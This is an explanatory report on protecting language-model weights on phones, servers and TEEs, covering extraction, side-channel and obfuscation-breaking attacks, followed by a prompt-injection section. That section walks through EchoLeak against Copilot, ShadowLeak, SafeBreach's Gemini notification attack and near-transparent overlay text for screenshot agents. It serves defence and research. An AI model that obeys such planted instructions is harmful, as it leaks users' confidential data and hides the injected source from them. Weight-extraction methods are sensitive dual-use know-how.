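In October 2025, researchers from Purdue University and Georgia Tech published TEE.fail, an attack on the protected environments of Intel's and AMD's server processors. The attacker places a device called an interposer between the processor and its DDR5 memory to record the data passing between them (SecurityWeek). The device costs less than $1,000 to build from ordinary electronic equipment (The Hacker News, 2025).

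The recorded data is encrypted, but the same value at the same address always becomes the same scrambled value. An attacker who knows some of the original values can build a dictionary and look up scrambled values when they reappear. This works best for data with few possible values. The method was enough to recover secret keys, including attestation keys from fully updated machines.

An attacker who steals an attestation key can forge the statement that the key server relies on. The researchers used such keys to defeat the protection of Nvidia's GPUs and run AI workloads without it. If a weight owner's key server accepted a forged attestation, it would send the decryption key to a machine whose memory the attacker could read, so the attacker wouldn't need to recover a trillion weights one by one from the memory connection.

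TEE.fail came a few weeks after two similar attacks, WireTap and Battering RAM. Intel (2025) notes that those attacks were specific to older processors with DDR4 memory, and that TEE.fail extends WireTap to newer processors. Intel still considers such physical attacks outside the scope of its protection. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) takes the same position and announces no plans for a fix.

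Confidential computing remains useful against a remote administrator or someone who breaks into the operating system over the network. It is much weaker against a technician who can open the server, and a company that rents its servers depends on the provider to choose and supervise those technicians. The owner can make a forged attestation less useful by releasing keys only to listed machines on its own network. Fitting an interposer normally requires switching off the server and removing a memory module, so after an unexplained shutdown, someone should inspect the machine before the key server sends it a decryption key again.

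## Testing how easily weights can be copied from a device

An attacker has to get into a data centre and open a server to fit an interposer, whereas the owner of a phone already has the whole machine and as much time as they like. A developer that ships its own weights should therefore pay someone to try to copy them before release, using a test phone that gives the tester full control. The tester first looks for a readable model file, then searches the app's memory while the model runs. Measuring power use or cache activity takes far more work and makes sense only if both attempts fail.

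### Looking for a readable file

An Android app is a compressed package that anyone can unpack with free tools. Model files often have recognisable endings, such as .tflite for Google's mobile format, but searching by name misses many of them. *Mind Your Weight(s)* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2020) checked 100 apps by hand and found that 24 followed no clear naming convention. Its tool, ModelXRay, therefore also looks at folder names and whether the app contains machine-learning libraries. The paper found 109 apps with the libraries but no model. Some apps download their model later, so the tester should install and run the app too.

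ModelXRay then estimates whether a file is encrypted by calculating its entropy,

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of bytes in the file that have the value i. If all 256 possible values are equally common, H is 8. Encryption makes bytes look random, so Sun and colleagues treated files at about 7.99 or above as encrypted. Unencrypted models in one app store typically scored between 3.5 and 7.5. A 4-bit language model probably scores near the top of that range or above it, because quantization leaves less redundancy in each byte. Trying to open the file with standard software is a more direct test.

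A file that standard software can't open may still be easy to copy. Apple's devices run models in a compiled format with no public decompiler. In *A First Look at On-device Models in iOS Apps*, Hu, Huang and colleagues (2023) treated weights in this format as hidden. In *Harvesting Apple's Orchard*, Agyemang, Asante and colleagues (2026) examined 1,137 model files from Apple's operating systems, more than half of them from firmware images that anyone can download. They found readable weights in 368 files and also converted 155 of 855 compiled models into a form that Apple's desktop tools can load.

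The 368 files include copies of the same model for different devices, and some weight data passed the readability test only because every sampled number was the same. The models are small ones for tasks such as filtering text messages, and the study has no result for Apple's large language model. Apple declined the researchers' three reports, saying the flaws didn't cross a security boundary. None of them was about readable weights, so it's unclear whether Apple considers these weights secret.

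### Searching the app's memory

Encryption protects a model file in storage or on its way to the phone. To run the model, the app has to decrypt the weights, because computing on encrypted weights is far too slow. The phone therefore needs the key and holds readable weights in its memory.

Sun and colleagues built a second tool, ModelXtractor, to copy decrypted models from memory. It uses Frida, a program that inserts code into a running app. The inserted code notes each large block of memory the app requests and copies the block just before the app releases it, when the model is usually complete and decrypted. The tool recognises a model by typical layer names or version marks, or because the block is as large as the encrypted file.

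One app encrypted each of its models, packed them into an archive and encrypted the archive as well. ModelXtractor still recovered the models, because the app had to undo every layer of encryption before using them.

A developer can search memory for the weights more easily than an attacker can, because the developer knows them and can look for a short run of them, allowing for any rearrangement by the inference engine. The search should continue after the model has answered, because apps often leave decrypted weights in memory. The largest model in Sun and colleagues' list of extracted models was 20 MB, and a 1.5 GB language model should be harder to overlook. An engine could decrypt one layer at a time and never hold the complete model, but an attacker could then collect the layers one by one.

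Attackers can also use a model without copying it. *DeMistify* (Ren, Zuo and colleagues, 2024) presents a tool that finds the functions an app calls to run its model, works out their order and inputs, and calls them from a script. The app loads and decrypts the model as usual, then runs it on whatever input the attacker supplies. The tester should try this too, because an attacker could use the model for free even if the developer had hidden the weights perfectly.

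### Measuring power use and caches

If the weights never appear in ordinary memory, for example because the model runs in a trusted execution environment, an attacker can try to infer them from the chip's behaviour. Changing bits in a chip takes energy, so its power use and electromagnetic emissions depend slightly on the numbers it processes. In correlation power analysis, the attacker feeds the model known inputs, guesses a weight and predicts which results should take more power to compute.

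Suppose the weight is either 3 or 5, and the chip uses more power when a result has more ones in binary.

| Input | Result if the weight is 3 | Result if the weight is 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9 = 1001 (2 ones) | 15 = 1111 (4 ones) |
| 5 | 15 = 1111 (4 ones) | 25 = 11001 (3 ones) |
| 7 | 21 = 10101 (3 ones) | 35 = 100011 (3 ones) |

If the three measurements are low, high and medium, the weight is probably 3. Real measurements are noisy, so the attacker repeats them many times and chooses the weight whose predictions fit best. An 8-bit weight has only 256 possible values to try.

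In *Kraken*, Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026) used this method on a Jetson Orin Nano, a small Nvidia computer for running AI on devices, by holding a probe close to the chip. A graphics chip performs many calculations at once, which blurs the signal from each, so they modelled the combined energy of 32 threads working together. They also combined measurements of several results that depended on the same weight. This let them extract weights from an image network with two layers of 32 small filters each.

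That is far fewer than 3 billion weights. Horvath and colleagues did only an exploratory analysis of language models, using a desktop graphics card whose emissions they could detect through glass from 100 cm away. But they point out that an attacker may not need every weight. Many developers adapt a public model with LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small addition to them. For a matrix of 4,096 × 4,096 weights, the addition can be the product of a 4,096 × 8 matrix and an 8 × 4,096 matrix, so the attacker needs 65,536 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

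A device may leak its user's text before it leaks the language model's weights. *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs* (2026) describes recovering the model's output and the user's prompts from electromagnetic emissions.

Processor caches mostly reveal a model's structure. In a Prime+Probe attack, the attacker's program fills part of the cache with its own data, waits while the model runs and then times reading the data back. A slow read means the model has pushed that data out. The pattern of slow reads shows which operations ran and in what order. Huang and colleagues describe an attack, DeepCache, that uses this method to recover the types of operation and their settings. Many language models follow published designs, so this test is less important for them than the memory search.

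### What researchers found in real apps

These studies measured how often the methods work outside the laboratory.

| Study | Age of the apps or files | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | Published in 2020 | 1,468 Android apps with models, out of 46,753 | 41% of apps had no encrypted models; memory search worked on 18 of 29 apps |
| Ren and colleagues | September 2021 | 1,511 Android apps with 15,435 models | 61% of models readable; tool could use the models in 1,250 apps (83%) |
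| Hu and colleagues | Up to September 2022 | 334 iOS apps with 1,883 models | Average model size 0.45 MB |
| Nayan and colleagues | From 2020 | About 16,500 models from 210,000 Android app packages | 49% of models readable, or 34% counting each model once; memory search failed on all 10 apps tried |
| Agyemang and colleagues | Mostly 2025 and 2026 | 1,137 files from Apple's systems | 368 with readable weights |

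The 41% figure combines app stores with very different encryption rates. Most of the apps in that study came from 360 Mobile Assistant, a Chinese store where 66% of apps with models encrypted them, compared with 26% on Google Play. Sun and colleagues contacted 12 companies whose models they had obtained. Five replied, and two of those said they had no practical way to protect their models.

Ren and colleagues classed only 2% of models as encrypted. Another 37% were in custom formats that common software couldn't open. These formats gave little protection against reuse because the tool runs the app's own code. The tool worked on 88% of the 821 apps that used these formats.

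Nayan, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *All You Need to Know About On-Device ML Model Extraction*, measured the gap between research and practice. Unpacking apps worked about as well as earlier studies had reported, but more advanced attacks did much worse. ModelXtractor supported only 27 of the encrypted models in their collection, and the researchers couldn't get a complete, useful model from any of the 10 they chose at random. Some apps blocked the inserted code, and others required a local bank account or a phone number from a particular country before they would run the model.

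Sun and colleagues had met the same obstacles. They tried 82 apps but got the model to run in only 29. Their success rate was 62% of those 29 (the paper prints 66%), or 22% of all 82. The first figure is more relevant to a developer, who can always get their own model to run. An attacker who wants one particular model may also be willing to do what the app requires to run it, such as opening a bank account.

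The tools for side-channel attacks worked no better. DeepSniffer, which infers a model's structure from memory activity, reproduced its published results but failed on models from real apps because their log files were incompatible. Nayan and colleagues couldn't run another attack, DeepSteal, because it supported only four outdated hardware architectures. These failures show that the published tools are hard to use on real products, but they are weak evidence that the products are safe, since a determined attacker could adapt the tools.

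Most of the models in the app studies were small image models, for tasks such as recognising faces or reading bank cards. More recently, Liu, Zhuo and colleagues (2025), in *LLMAID*, identified what AI functions Android apps contain, and 55% of the components they found were for computer vision. *LLMs in Mobile Apps* (2025) looked at how developers add language models to 149 open-source Android apps. Neither study tested whether anyone could copy the weights. Even *TZ-LLM* (2025), which proposes a way to protect language models on phones, relies on an earlier study of apps for its claim that most leave their models unprotected. There is still no good estimate of the share of apps with language models that leave the weights readable.

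### Gemini Nano on users' computers

Chrome is the clearest case of a proprietary language model stored on ordinary computers. In January 2025, *What does Gemini think about your brand?* (Petrovic, 2025) described a 3 GB file containing the weights of Gemini Nano in Chrome Dev, a test version of the browser. A configuration file in Chrome's user data folder contained a prompt for spotting scam websites, and Petrovic could read most of the prompt in a hex editor.

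By May 2026, Chrome was downloading a multi-gigabyte file called weights.bin to desktop computers by default. Some people took it for spyware, and Google confirmed that it was Gemini Nano, according to Android Authority's *Google weighs in on Chrome's weights.bin controversy* (2026). In February, Google had begun adding a setting that lets users remove the model and stop further downloads. Removing the model frees disk space but doesn't delete copies that someone has already made.

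A tester would find this file in minutes. Running it outside Chrome is harder because, according to Petrovic, the definition of the model is secret. Without that definition, an attacker doesn't know which of the file's billions of numbers each calculation uses. Neither Petrovic nor Android Authority reports that anyone had solved this problem. But Chrome has to contain software that can run the model, and someone could study that software to work out the format, much as Agyemang and colleagues did with Apple's. A developer in Google's position should assume that people can copy the file, and should ask the tester how long it takes to get the copy running.

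### What a copied model is worth

An attacker with a working copy of a model can use it without paying. Sun and colleagues report that a licence for one company's offline face-recognition software cost $50,000 to $200,000 a year. They roughly estimated that developing a model costs about $772,000, mostly for five engineers' salaries over one year, though a language model can cost far more. They also found 60 cases in which different companies' apps used the same licence, so some developers were probably already using models they hadn't paid for.

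Nayan and colleagues point out that to use a copied image model, an attacker has to find out what input it expects and what its outputs mean. This should be easier with a language model, which takes in text and produces text, especially if the file includes the vocabulary and chat template, as GGUF files usually do.

A copy also lets an attacker test attacks offline as often as they like. A provider can limit requests to its server and notice suspicious ones, but nobody monitors a copy on the attacker's own computer. Agyemang and colleagues tested Apple's text-message filter for Indian English this way. It classified all 20 of their test messages correctly, but inserting invisible characters changed its classification of 13 (65%). The iPhone and iPad versions of the model were identical, so the same trick worked on both. Twenty messages are too few to estimate the general success rate well,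 and the researchers didn't check whether altered messages reached anyone's inbox. An attacker could search a copied language model in the same way for prompts that defeat its safety training, then use them against everyone who has that version.

A copied model can also help attackers target related models. Hu and colleagues used models from Android apps to prepare misleading inputs for the iOS versions of the same apps, whose weights they couldn't read. Across ten iOS models, the average success rate was 75%. Protecting a model on one platform is therefore less effective if a similar model is readable on another.

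### When copying does little harm

Many apps don't need to keep their weights secret. *FlexServe* (2026) lists Llama, Phi-4, Qwen3 and Gemma among the model families released in versions small enough for phones. If an app contains an unmodified copy of one of these, someone who extracts it gains nothing they couldn't have downloaded. Attackers can already test the public version offline, so hiding the app's copy wouldn't prevent that.

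The app studies count a readable model file as unprotected whether or not its developer wanted to protect it, so the 49% in Nayan and colleagues' study isn't the share of developers who tried to protect their models and failed.

The tester should still check what the developer has added to a public model, such as a LoRA adapter, a confidential system prompt or an access key. The adapter may be the only part of the weights worth protecting. At the ratio in the LoRA example, an adapter for a 3-billion-parameter model would have about 12 million weights. It would take up 24 MB at 16 bits per weight, compared with 1.5 GB for the 4-bit model it modifies.

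## Choosing a protection for weights on a device

A developer who wants to hide a model's weights can make them harder to read, run them in a part of the phone that its owner can't inspect, or keep them off the phone. Protection on the phone can at best limit an attacker to sending prompts and reading the app's answers, and the attacker could still train a copy of the model on those answers.

### Disguising the file and tying it to the app

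Obfuscation rewrites a model so that standard software can't interpret it but the app still can. *ModelObfuscator* (2023) describes a tool that does this for TFLite, Google's mobile format. The tool disguises the model's structure, then recompiles the TFLite library to run the disguised model, and the app ships with both. A thief who unpacks the app has to study the altered library as well as the model file.

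The phone still has to carry out the real calculation, and an attacker can watch it do so. *DynaMO* (2024) describes an attack that inserted code into running apps and extracted information from models that earlier tools had obfuscated. The paper also presents an obfuscation tool that links the disguised operations to one another, which makes the disguise more random. The tool resisted model-reading tools and the paper's own attack without making the models less accurate, but an attacker who knows how it works might do better.

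Obfuscation also fails against a thief who calls the app's own functions, as the DeMistify tool did. It probably protects language models less than other models, since the thief often already knows their structure and needs only the weights.

A developer can also bind the model to its app, which Huang and colleagues call model authorization. For example, the app can check its own signature and unlock the weights only if the app is unaltered. The check adds a delay, mostly at start-up. It stops someone from using the model file in another app, but the phone's owner can run the original app and copy the unlocked weights from memory, or remove the check.

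Both methods are worth a few days of a developer's time because they stop people who would copy a file but wouldn't reverse-engineer an app. They don't justify shipping a model whose theft would ruin the company.

### Using the operating system's model

An app that calls Apple's built-in model or Gemini Nano through Android's AICore gets answers without receiving the weights. To copy the weights, a thief has to break into the operating system or find them in the vendor's files, as Agyemang and colleagues did with some of Apple's smaller models.

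This arrangement protects Apple's or Google's weights, and the developer has no weights for anyone to steal. But the developer can't choose the model, has to retest the app when an update changes the model, and needs an alternative for phones without it. A developer who adds their own adapter has to protect it like any other weights on the phone.

### Running the whole model in a TEE

Phones with Arm processors usually provide a TEE through TrustZone, which divides the processor into two "worlds". Android and its apps run in the normal world. The TEE is the secure world, which has its own small operating system and protected memory.

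Phone makers designed the secure world for small jobs such as storing keys. It normally can't use the phone's AI accelerator, and each of its few protected memory regions must be one unbroken block. *TZ-LLM* reports the delays that result when a design doesn't work around these limits. With an 8-billion-parameter model on a development board, the ordinary processor took 164 seconds to process a 512-token prompt. Setting up memory and loading the model added 11.6 seconds.

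TZ-LLM removes most of this delay in two ways. It loads and decrypts weights in the order the model needs them, so the first layers can run while later ones are still loading. It also lets the secure world temporarily use the accelerator. The full driver, about 60,000 lines of code, stays in the normal world, while a secure driver of about 1,000 lines checks and starts the protected jobs.

In tests on four models with 1.1 to 8 billion parameters, TZ-LLM's protection lengthened the time to first token by 5.2% to 28.3% and slowed generation by 1.3% to 4.9%. The first range is relative to an unprotected model that also loads its weights from flash storage for every request. Compared with an unprotected model that keeps its weights in memory, TZ-LLM increased the time to first token by 8.1% to 21.2% on two benchmarks with longer prompts, but by 2.5 to 3.7 times on short chat messages. Keeping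 some of the weights in protected memory between requests reduces the delay but leaves less memory for other apps.

*FlexServe* does not need an unbroken block of memory. A small monitor below Android keeps Android from seeing the memory pages that hold the model. Android can still request pages back when other apps need them. Reserving 8 GB took 0.57 seconds, compared with 6.4 seconds for an unbroken block. On average, the first token arrived 10 times sooner than with a simple TrustZone design, and 2.4 times sooner than with one that used the accelerator and overlapped its loading steps. Generation was 0.57% to 6.29% slower than without protection, and other apps kept 97.2% of their normal performance.

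TZ-LLM had rejected hiding pages this way because it slows other apps continuously, by 2% on average and up to 9.8% in its tests. To address this, FlexServe switches the mechanism off when no protected model is running.

Neither design covers physical attacks or side channels, which is a serious gap when the attacker owns the phone. TrustZone doesn't encrypt memory, so someone with the equipment to read the memory chips could still get the weights. Reading the chips takes far more skill than running Frida, and most thieves would give up.

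For most developers, the bigger obstacle is getting permission to use the secure world. FlexServe runs as a trusted application that the device vendor has to sign, and it needs the monitor installed beneath Android. A phone maker could build this into its products, but an app developer can't add it through an app store. Both systems are prototypes on development boards.

### Splitting the model

Many researchers have tried to get the security of a TEE without giving it an accelerator. The TEE runs the light steps itself, such as normalisation, and sends the heavy matrix multiplications to an ordinary graphics chip, which the phone's owner can observe. The TEE disguises the weights before sending them. The chip multiplies the input by the disguised weights, and the TEE corrects the result.

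The speed advantage can be large. *LoRO* (Xiong, 2025) reported an average delay 1.49 times that of the unprotected model, compared with 112 times for running everything in the TEE.

Correcting the result must take much less work than the multiplication itself. *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a simple case to explain why this is difficult. The TEE could hide the weights well by adding an independent random number to each one. But to correct the result, it would have to multiply the input by all those random numbers, which is as much work as the original multiplication. Practical schemes therefore use disguises with a simple pattern, which an attacker can look for.

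### How ArrowMatch sees through a disguise

Most of these schemes treat each column of a weight matrix as a vector, multiply it by a secret number and shuffle the columns. *Game of Arrows* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) showed that this leaves the direction of each vector intact. Companies usually fine-tune a public model, and fine-tuning changes directions only slightly, so an attacker can use them to match the shuffled columns to those of the public model.

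Suppose a layer has three columns of three numbers each.

| Column | Public base model | Private fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (10, 0, 5) | (10, 1, 5) |
| 2 | (0, 10, 1) | (−1, 10, 1) |
| 3 | (−10, −10, 0) | (−9, −11, 0) |

The TEE multiplies the private columns by 4, 3 and 2 and shuffles them. The attacker sees the vectors on the left of the next table and calculates their cosine similarity to each public column. The similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions.

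| Disguised vector | Similarity to public column 1 | To column 2 | To column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (−3, 30, 3) | −0.04 | 1.00 | −0.63 |
| (−18, −22, 0) | −0.57 | −0.77 | 1.00 |
| (40, 4, 20) | 1.00 | 0.13 | −0.69 |

Each row has one obvious match, so the attacker can undo the shuffle. The first vector belongs in column 2. Shrinking it to the length of the public column gives about (−1, 9.95, 1), almost exactly the private weights. Wang and colleagues' attack, ArrowMatch, then corrects the remaining errors in length by training on a set of the model's answers less than 1% the size of the original training data. It matched over 98% of the vectors correctly. The stolen models did 1.67 times as well as copies made without the weights, while copies made with the undisguised weights did 1.70 times as well.

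### ArrowCloak and the attacks on it

Wang and colleagues proposed ArrowCloak, a defence that also changes the columns' directions. The TEE combines the private columns into a secret vector v and adds a different multiple of it to each column. In the example, v is the sum of the private columns, (0, 0, 6). Adding 20, 30 and 10 times v to the three disguised vectors gives (−3, 30, 123), (−18, −22, 180) and (40, 4, 80). All three are now most similar to public column 1, so ArrowMatch fails.

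The TEE can still correct the result with little computation. For the input (1, 1, 1), the graphics chip computes −3 + 30 + 123 = 150 for the first vector. The TEE computes the product of the same input and v, which is 6, then subtracts 20 × 6 from 150 and divides by 3. The result is 10, the same as the product of the input and the private column (−1, 10, 1). The TEE needs to compute the product with v only once per input, however many columns there are.

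A year later, Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) broke ArrowCloak in *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure*. Their attack relies on every column containing a multiple of the same vector. In a real layer, which has hundreds of columns or more, this shared direction stands out enough for singular value decomposition to find it. The attacker then ignores that direction. The example's three columns are too few to find the direction reliably, but ignoring it there means dropping the third number from each column, which leaves (−3, 30), (−18, −22) and (40, 4). Their matches with (0, 10), (−10, −10) and (10, 0) are obvious again.

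After matching the columns, the attacker estimates how much of v each one contains and subtracts it. The attack recovered at least 99.92% of the matches on each of six models without sending the protected model any prompts. It took 11.5 seconds on BERT-base, a small language model, and the rebuilt model gave the same answer as the original on 99.54% of test inputs.

Wang and colleagues argued that undoing ArrowCloak was as hard as Learning with Errors, a problem that modern cryptography relies on, and supported this by rewriting their equation to look like that problem. Liu and colleagues object that the proof has to run the other way, by showing that anyone who could break ArrowCloak could also solve Learning with Errors. An equation can look like a hard problem and still be easy to solve, and the 11.5-second attack shows that ArrowCloak can be undone quickly in practice.

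Adding more secret vectors improves protection but quickly increases the TEE's work. With 512 of them on BERT-base, the rebuilt model agreed with the original only 48% of the time. But the TEE then needed about as much arithmetic for its corrections as it would have needed to do all the protected multiplications itself, so there was no reason to use the graphics chip.

Zhou and colleagues found that the problem extends beyond ArrowCloak. Their attack, Collapse, defeated five published schemes, including LoRO, and a combination of all the common disguises. The model copies it produced averaged about 90% accuracy on the test tasks, compared with 91% for an attacker with the undisguised weights and 63% for one with no weights. Several schemes change the disguise regularly to keep attackers from gathering evidence about it, but Collapse exploits these changes when attacking the combined disguise,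 by comparing four disguised versions of the same matrix.

The paper proposes a new disguise that mixes columns and rows together, which brought the attacker back to 62%. It tests the disguise only against the existing version of Collapse and states that it doesn't claim general security. ArrowCloak also stopped the attack it was designed for when it was first tested.

The evidence against splitting comes from models of up to about 1.5 billion parameters, but the attacks don't depend on a model being small. Liu and colleagues' analysis suggests that the shared direction is easier to find in wider layers. The attacks require the public base model. They would be harder against a company that trained its model from scratch and never published a related version, but few small companies can do that.

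Splitting can also be slow. Zhou and colleagues' prototype took 923 milliseconds to run one block of BERT-base with ArrowCloak, and the graphics chip was working for only 6 of them. Disguising the data, moving it and correcting the results took the rest. The prototype used Python and ordinary network sockets, so a commercial version should be faster, but *SLIM*, by Wang, Guan and colleagues, also describes existing schemes as either slow or insecure. According to *TZ-LLM*, many of them also don't work with quantized models, which rules them out for most phones.

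For models with LoRA adapters, *AegisGuard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) keeps inside the TEE only the adapters that would help a thief most, because keeping all of them there causes too much traffic with the graphics chip. The protected adapters don't need to be disguised, but the developer still needs access to a TEE.

### Android's protected virtual machine

Google may eventually make that access easier with AISeal, the protected virtual machine that Ang and Jiang announced on 7 October 2026. A virtual machine behaves like a separate computer inside the phone. A hypervisor, a small program that runs beneath Android, prevents Android from accessing the virtual machine's memory.

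AISeal currently protects databases of personal information, such as an index of the owner's messages and calendar. Google plans to run models inside it through "future integrations with AICore". An assistant could then read the calendar and write a summary inside the virtual machine, and only the summary would leave.

Developers therefore can't rely on AISeal to protect weights yet. Google also hasn't said that it will accept other companies' models or hide them from the phone's owner. The technology could probably do this, since a similar virtual machine in a research system called *ASGARD* protected models on existing Arm chips with almost no slowdown. *FlexServe* objects that a virtual machine needs its own operating system, and a phone may not have enough spare memory for one.

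### Proving ownership after a theft

A watermark helps the owner recognise a stolen model. *THEMIS* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a watermarking tool that an app store could use on finished apps, since many developers don't know how to add a watermark. The tool extracts the model, rebuilds it in an editable form, alters some weights to add a backdoor, and puts the model back into the app. The backdoor makes the model give a chosen answer to a secret input. If a suspicious app gives the same answer to that input, the owner has evidence of copying, even if the thief has encrypted the weights.

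THEMIS successfully marked the models in 327 of 403 Android apps (81%). The mark doesn't prevent anyone from copying or using a model. The owner has to find a suspicious app before checking it for the mark, so a thief who uses the model privately may never be caught. The main experiments used three image classifiers, so a developer of a language model would need to test whether the mark survives quantization and further training.

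### A choice for a small company

Suppose a company has fine-tuned a public 3-billion-parameter model to fill in insurance forms for veterinary clinics. The company's own contribution is a 24 MB adapter. The table lists the company's options.

| Protection | What a thief still has to do | Main cost | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obfuscation and app binding | Watch the app run, call its functions or search its memory | Some development work and a start-up check | The owner controls the app |
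| Operating system's model | Break into the system or find the vendor's files | No choice of model | Doesn't protect the company's own adapter |
| Whole model in a TEE | Find a flaw in the TEE or attack the hardware | Slower first token; the phone maker's cooperation | Physical attacks |
| Split model | Undo the disguise with the public base model | Data transfers and corrections | Published attacks recover the weights |
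| Watermark | Nothing | Possible loss of accuracy | Acts only after a theft |
| Adapter on a server | Break into the server or train on its answers | Computing, a network connection, less privacy | Copying through answers |

The company should first test whether the operating system's model fills in the forms well enough with a good prompt. If it does, the company has no weights of its own to protect. Otherwise, the company can rule out a TEE, because it can't get its code signed by every phone maker and AISeal doesn't run models yet. A split model would also need a TEE, and the company's model is the kind that ArrowMatch and its successors attack, since anyone can download its base model.

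That leaves shipping the adapter with light protection or keeping it on a server. A server costs less if the phone handles ordinary requests with the public model and sends only insurance forms to the server. If 10,000 users each make 20 requests a day and one request in ten involves a form, the server would answer 20,000 requests a day, or 10 million tokens at 500 tokens each. At 5,000 tokens per second, this would take about 33 minutes, compared with more than five and a half hours if the server handled every request. The company would also need spare capacity for busy mornings and would have to secure the server and the clinics' data.

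Running the base model on the phone and only the adapter on the server would be slow and wouldn't keep the adapter secret. The adapter acts inside the model's layers, so the phone would have to contact the server at least once per layer for every token. With 30 layers and 50 milliseconds per exchange, each token would take 1.5 seconds. The phone would also have both the adapter's input and its result, and a LoRA adapter only multiplies its input by a matrix. For a layer of width 4,096, the phone's owner could calculate that matrix after about 4,096 independent inputs.

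The choice then depends on what a competitor would gain. If another company could build a similar adapter from public forms in a few weeks, the veterinary company should obfuscate its own, ship it, and spend the rest of the money on improving the product. If the adapter was trained on years of confidential claims that nobody else has, it belongs on the server, with a login and a limit on each clinic's requests. Clinics with no connection would then have to wait to process their forms or make do with the public model.

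## Limiting the harm of prompt injection

Keeping an adapter on a server protects its weights, but the assistant that uses it still reads text written by strangers. If the model follows instructions in that text, whoever wrote them can use the data and permissions that the user gave the assistant. No known defence within the model reliably prevents this, so developers also have to limit what a hijacked assistant can do.

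### Why the model can't separate instructions from data

Suppose a user asks an assistant to summarize an e-mail that contains an instruction to first forward the latest invoice to a certain address. The model receives the request and the e-mail in one sequence of tokens and processes both with the same weights. Training makes the model more likely to follow the user's instructions than those in the e-mail, but the right wording can overcome this tendency.

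Databases once had a similar problem, but a program can now send a database the command and the values separately, so the database never runs a value as a command. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, point out that free-form language lacks the fixed structure needed for such a strict check. A developer also can't simply forbid the model to follow instructions in e-mails, because users sometimes ask it to do what a colleague requested in one.

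Serving software can make the confusion worse. Each marker that the chat template puts between messages is a special token with its own number in the vocabulary, and only the serving software should insert it. But some software joins all the text into one string before splitting it into tokens. If an e-mail contains the characters that spell a marker, the software can then convert them into the real marker, and the model receives what looks like a new user message in the middle of the e-mail.

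The software can avoid this by converting the e-mail to tokens separately, with special tokens switched off, so that the same characters become ordinary text. An attacker can still write in plain words that a new message from the user follows, and the model may treat the text after it as the user's. Many applications also paste documents into the user's message, so even correct markers wrongly label the document as coming from the user.

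### An office assistant with access to company data

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions by searching the e-mails and files they can open and adding the relevant ones to the model's prompt. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found that a stranger could steal company data from it by sending one e-mail. They named the attack EchoLeak.

Reddy and Gujral reconstruct the attack. The e-mail read like a business message to the employee, so Microsoft's classifier for injected instructions let it through. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, Copilot retrieved the e-mail along with internal documents. The e-mail's instructions made Copilot put confidential details into a web address in its answer. Copilot normally removed outside links, but its filter missed links that listed the address separately from the link text.

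The employee would still have had to click the link, so the attacker made it the address of an image, which the chat window loaded automatically. The window accepted images only from approved domains, but one of these belonged to a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch any address passed to it. The service contacted the attacker's server using an address that contained the confidential details. The e-mail also included an instruction for Copilot not to mention the e-mail, so the employee saw at most a broken image.

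The attack had to get past all of these checks, so a stricter rule at any one would have stopped it. Refusing to load outside images would probably have been the most dependable rule, because it works however the attacker words the e-mail.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that Microsoft rated the EchoLeak flaw 9.3 out of 10 for severity, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers and knew of no attack on a customer. EchoLeak shows that the method worked on a real product, but not that anyone lost data.

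The same paper describes ShadowLeak, a similar attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research feature when it was connected to Gmail. Hidden text in an e-mail told the agent to collect sensitive details from the inbox and visit a web address containing them. The agent runs on OpenAI's servers, so the request might never appear in the records of the user's browser or the company's network, and the company can't rely on its own monitoring to catch the leak.

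### A phone assistant with access to messages and apps

An assistant on a phone usually has access to less company data than Copilot, but it can control apps and household devices. It also reads messages from more places. SafeBreach's *Gemini's Secret Affair* (2026) describes an attack on Google's Gemini through Android notifications. Any message that triggered a notification could carry the attacker's instructions, whether it came by WhatsApp, Slack or SMS. The instructions reached the model when the user asked Gemini to read out the notifications.

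The simplest version changed only what Gemini told the user. The security company's researcher made it report a fake message from one of the victim's contacts. The attacker didn't need to know any names, because the instructions were to use the first real sender among the notifications. A driver who hears such a message can't easily check it on the screen.

Getting Gemini to act was harder, because Google had already strengthened it against an earlier attack. Hidden instructions to open a smart window as soon as the user said "yes" or "thanks" failed every time. But Gemini did open the window if it first output a request for permission and the user agreed. SafeBreach inferred that Google's check compared the user's last reply with Gemini's last output.

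The researcher therefore had Gemini ask for permission in a way that the user wouldn't notice. In one version, Gemini asked in Chinese whether to open the window and then asked in English whether that was all. An English speaker who took the Chinese for a glitch would answer "yes" to the second question, and the check would accept this as an answer to the first. In another version, the question appeared on the screen as the text of a link. Gemini didn't read the link aloud, but asked aloud whether the user was still there.

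Such a "yes" let the researcher open windows, save a false name in Gemini's long-term memory and schedule a daily task to read the user's recent messages. The memory belongs to the user's Google account, so a message to a phone could affect Gemini on the same person's computer. Another demonstration started a Zoom video call. Gemini opened only web addresses that Google considered safe, but it followed a redirect from one of them to the Zoom app.

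Google changed its content classifier to block the attack, and TechRepublic's *Malicious WhatsApp, Slack Alerts Could Have Exposed Millions of Android Users* reports no evidence that anyone used it on real victims. SafeBreach published demonstrations but no success rate, so it is unclear how often the attack would have worked.

The phone attack required more of its victim than EchoLeak did, because the user had to speak at the right moment. But voice assistants turn on the microphone after asking a question, which makes a reply likely. Both attacks also depended on the model's connections to other systems. Copilot could reach confidential files and an outside server, and Gemini could control the windows.

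### Text that only the model can see

Some phone agents take a screenshot, send it to a model that can read images, and tap or type as the model directs. *(A)I Sees What You Don't* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack in which a malicious app on the phone draws nearly transparent text over whatever the user is viewing. At 3% opacity, black text on a white background lowers a pixel's brightness only from 255 to about 247 on the usual 0-to-255 scale. A person is unlikely to notice the difference, but it is present in the screenshot.

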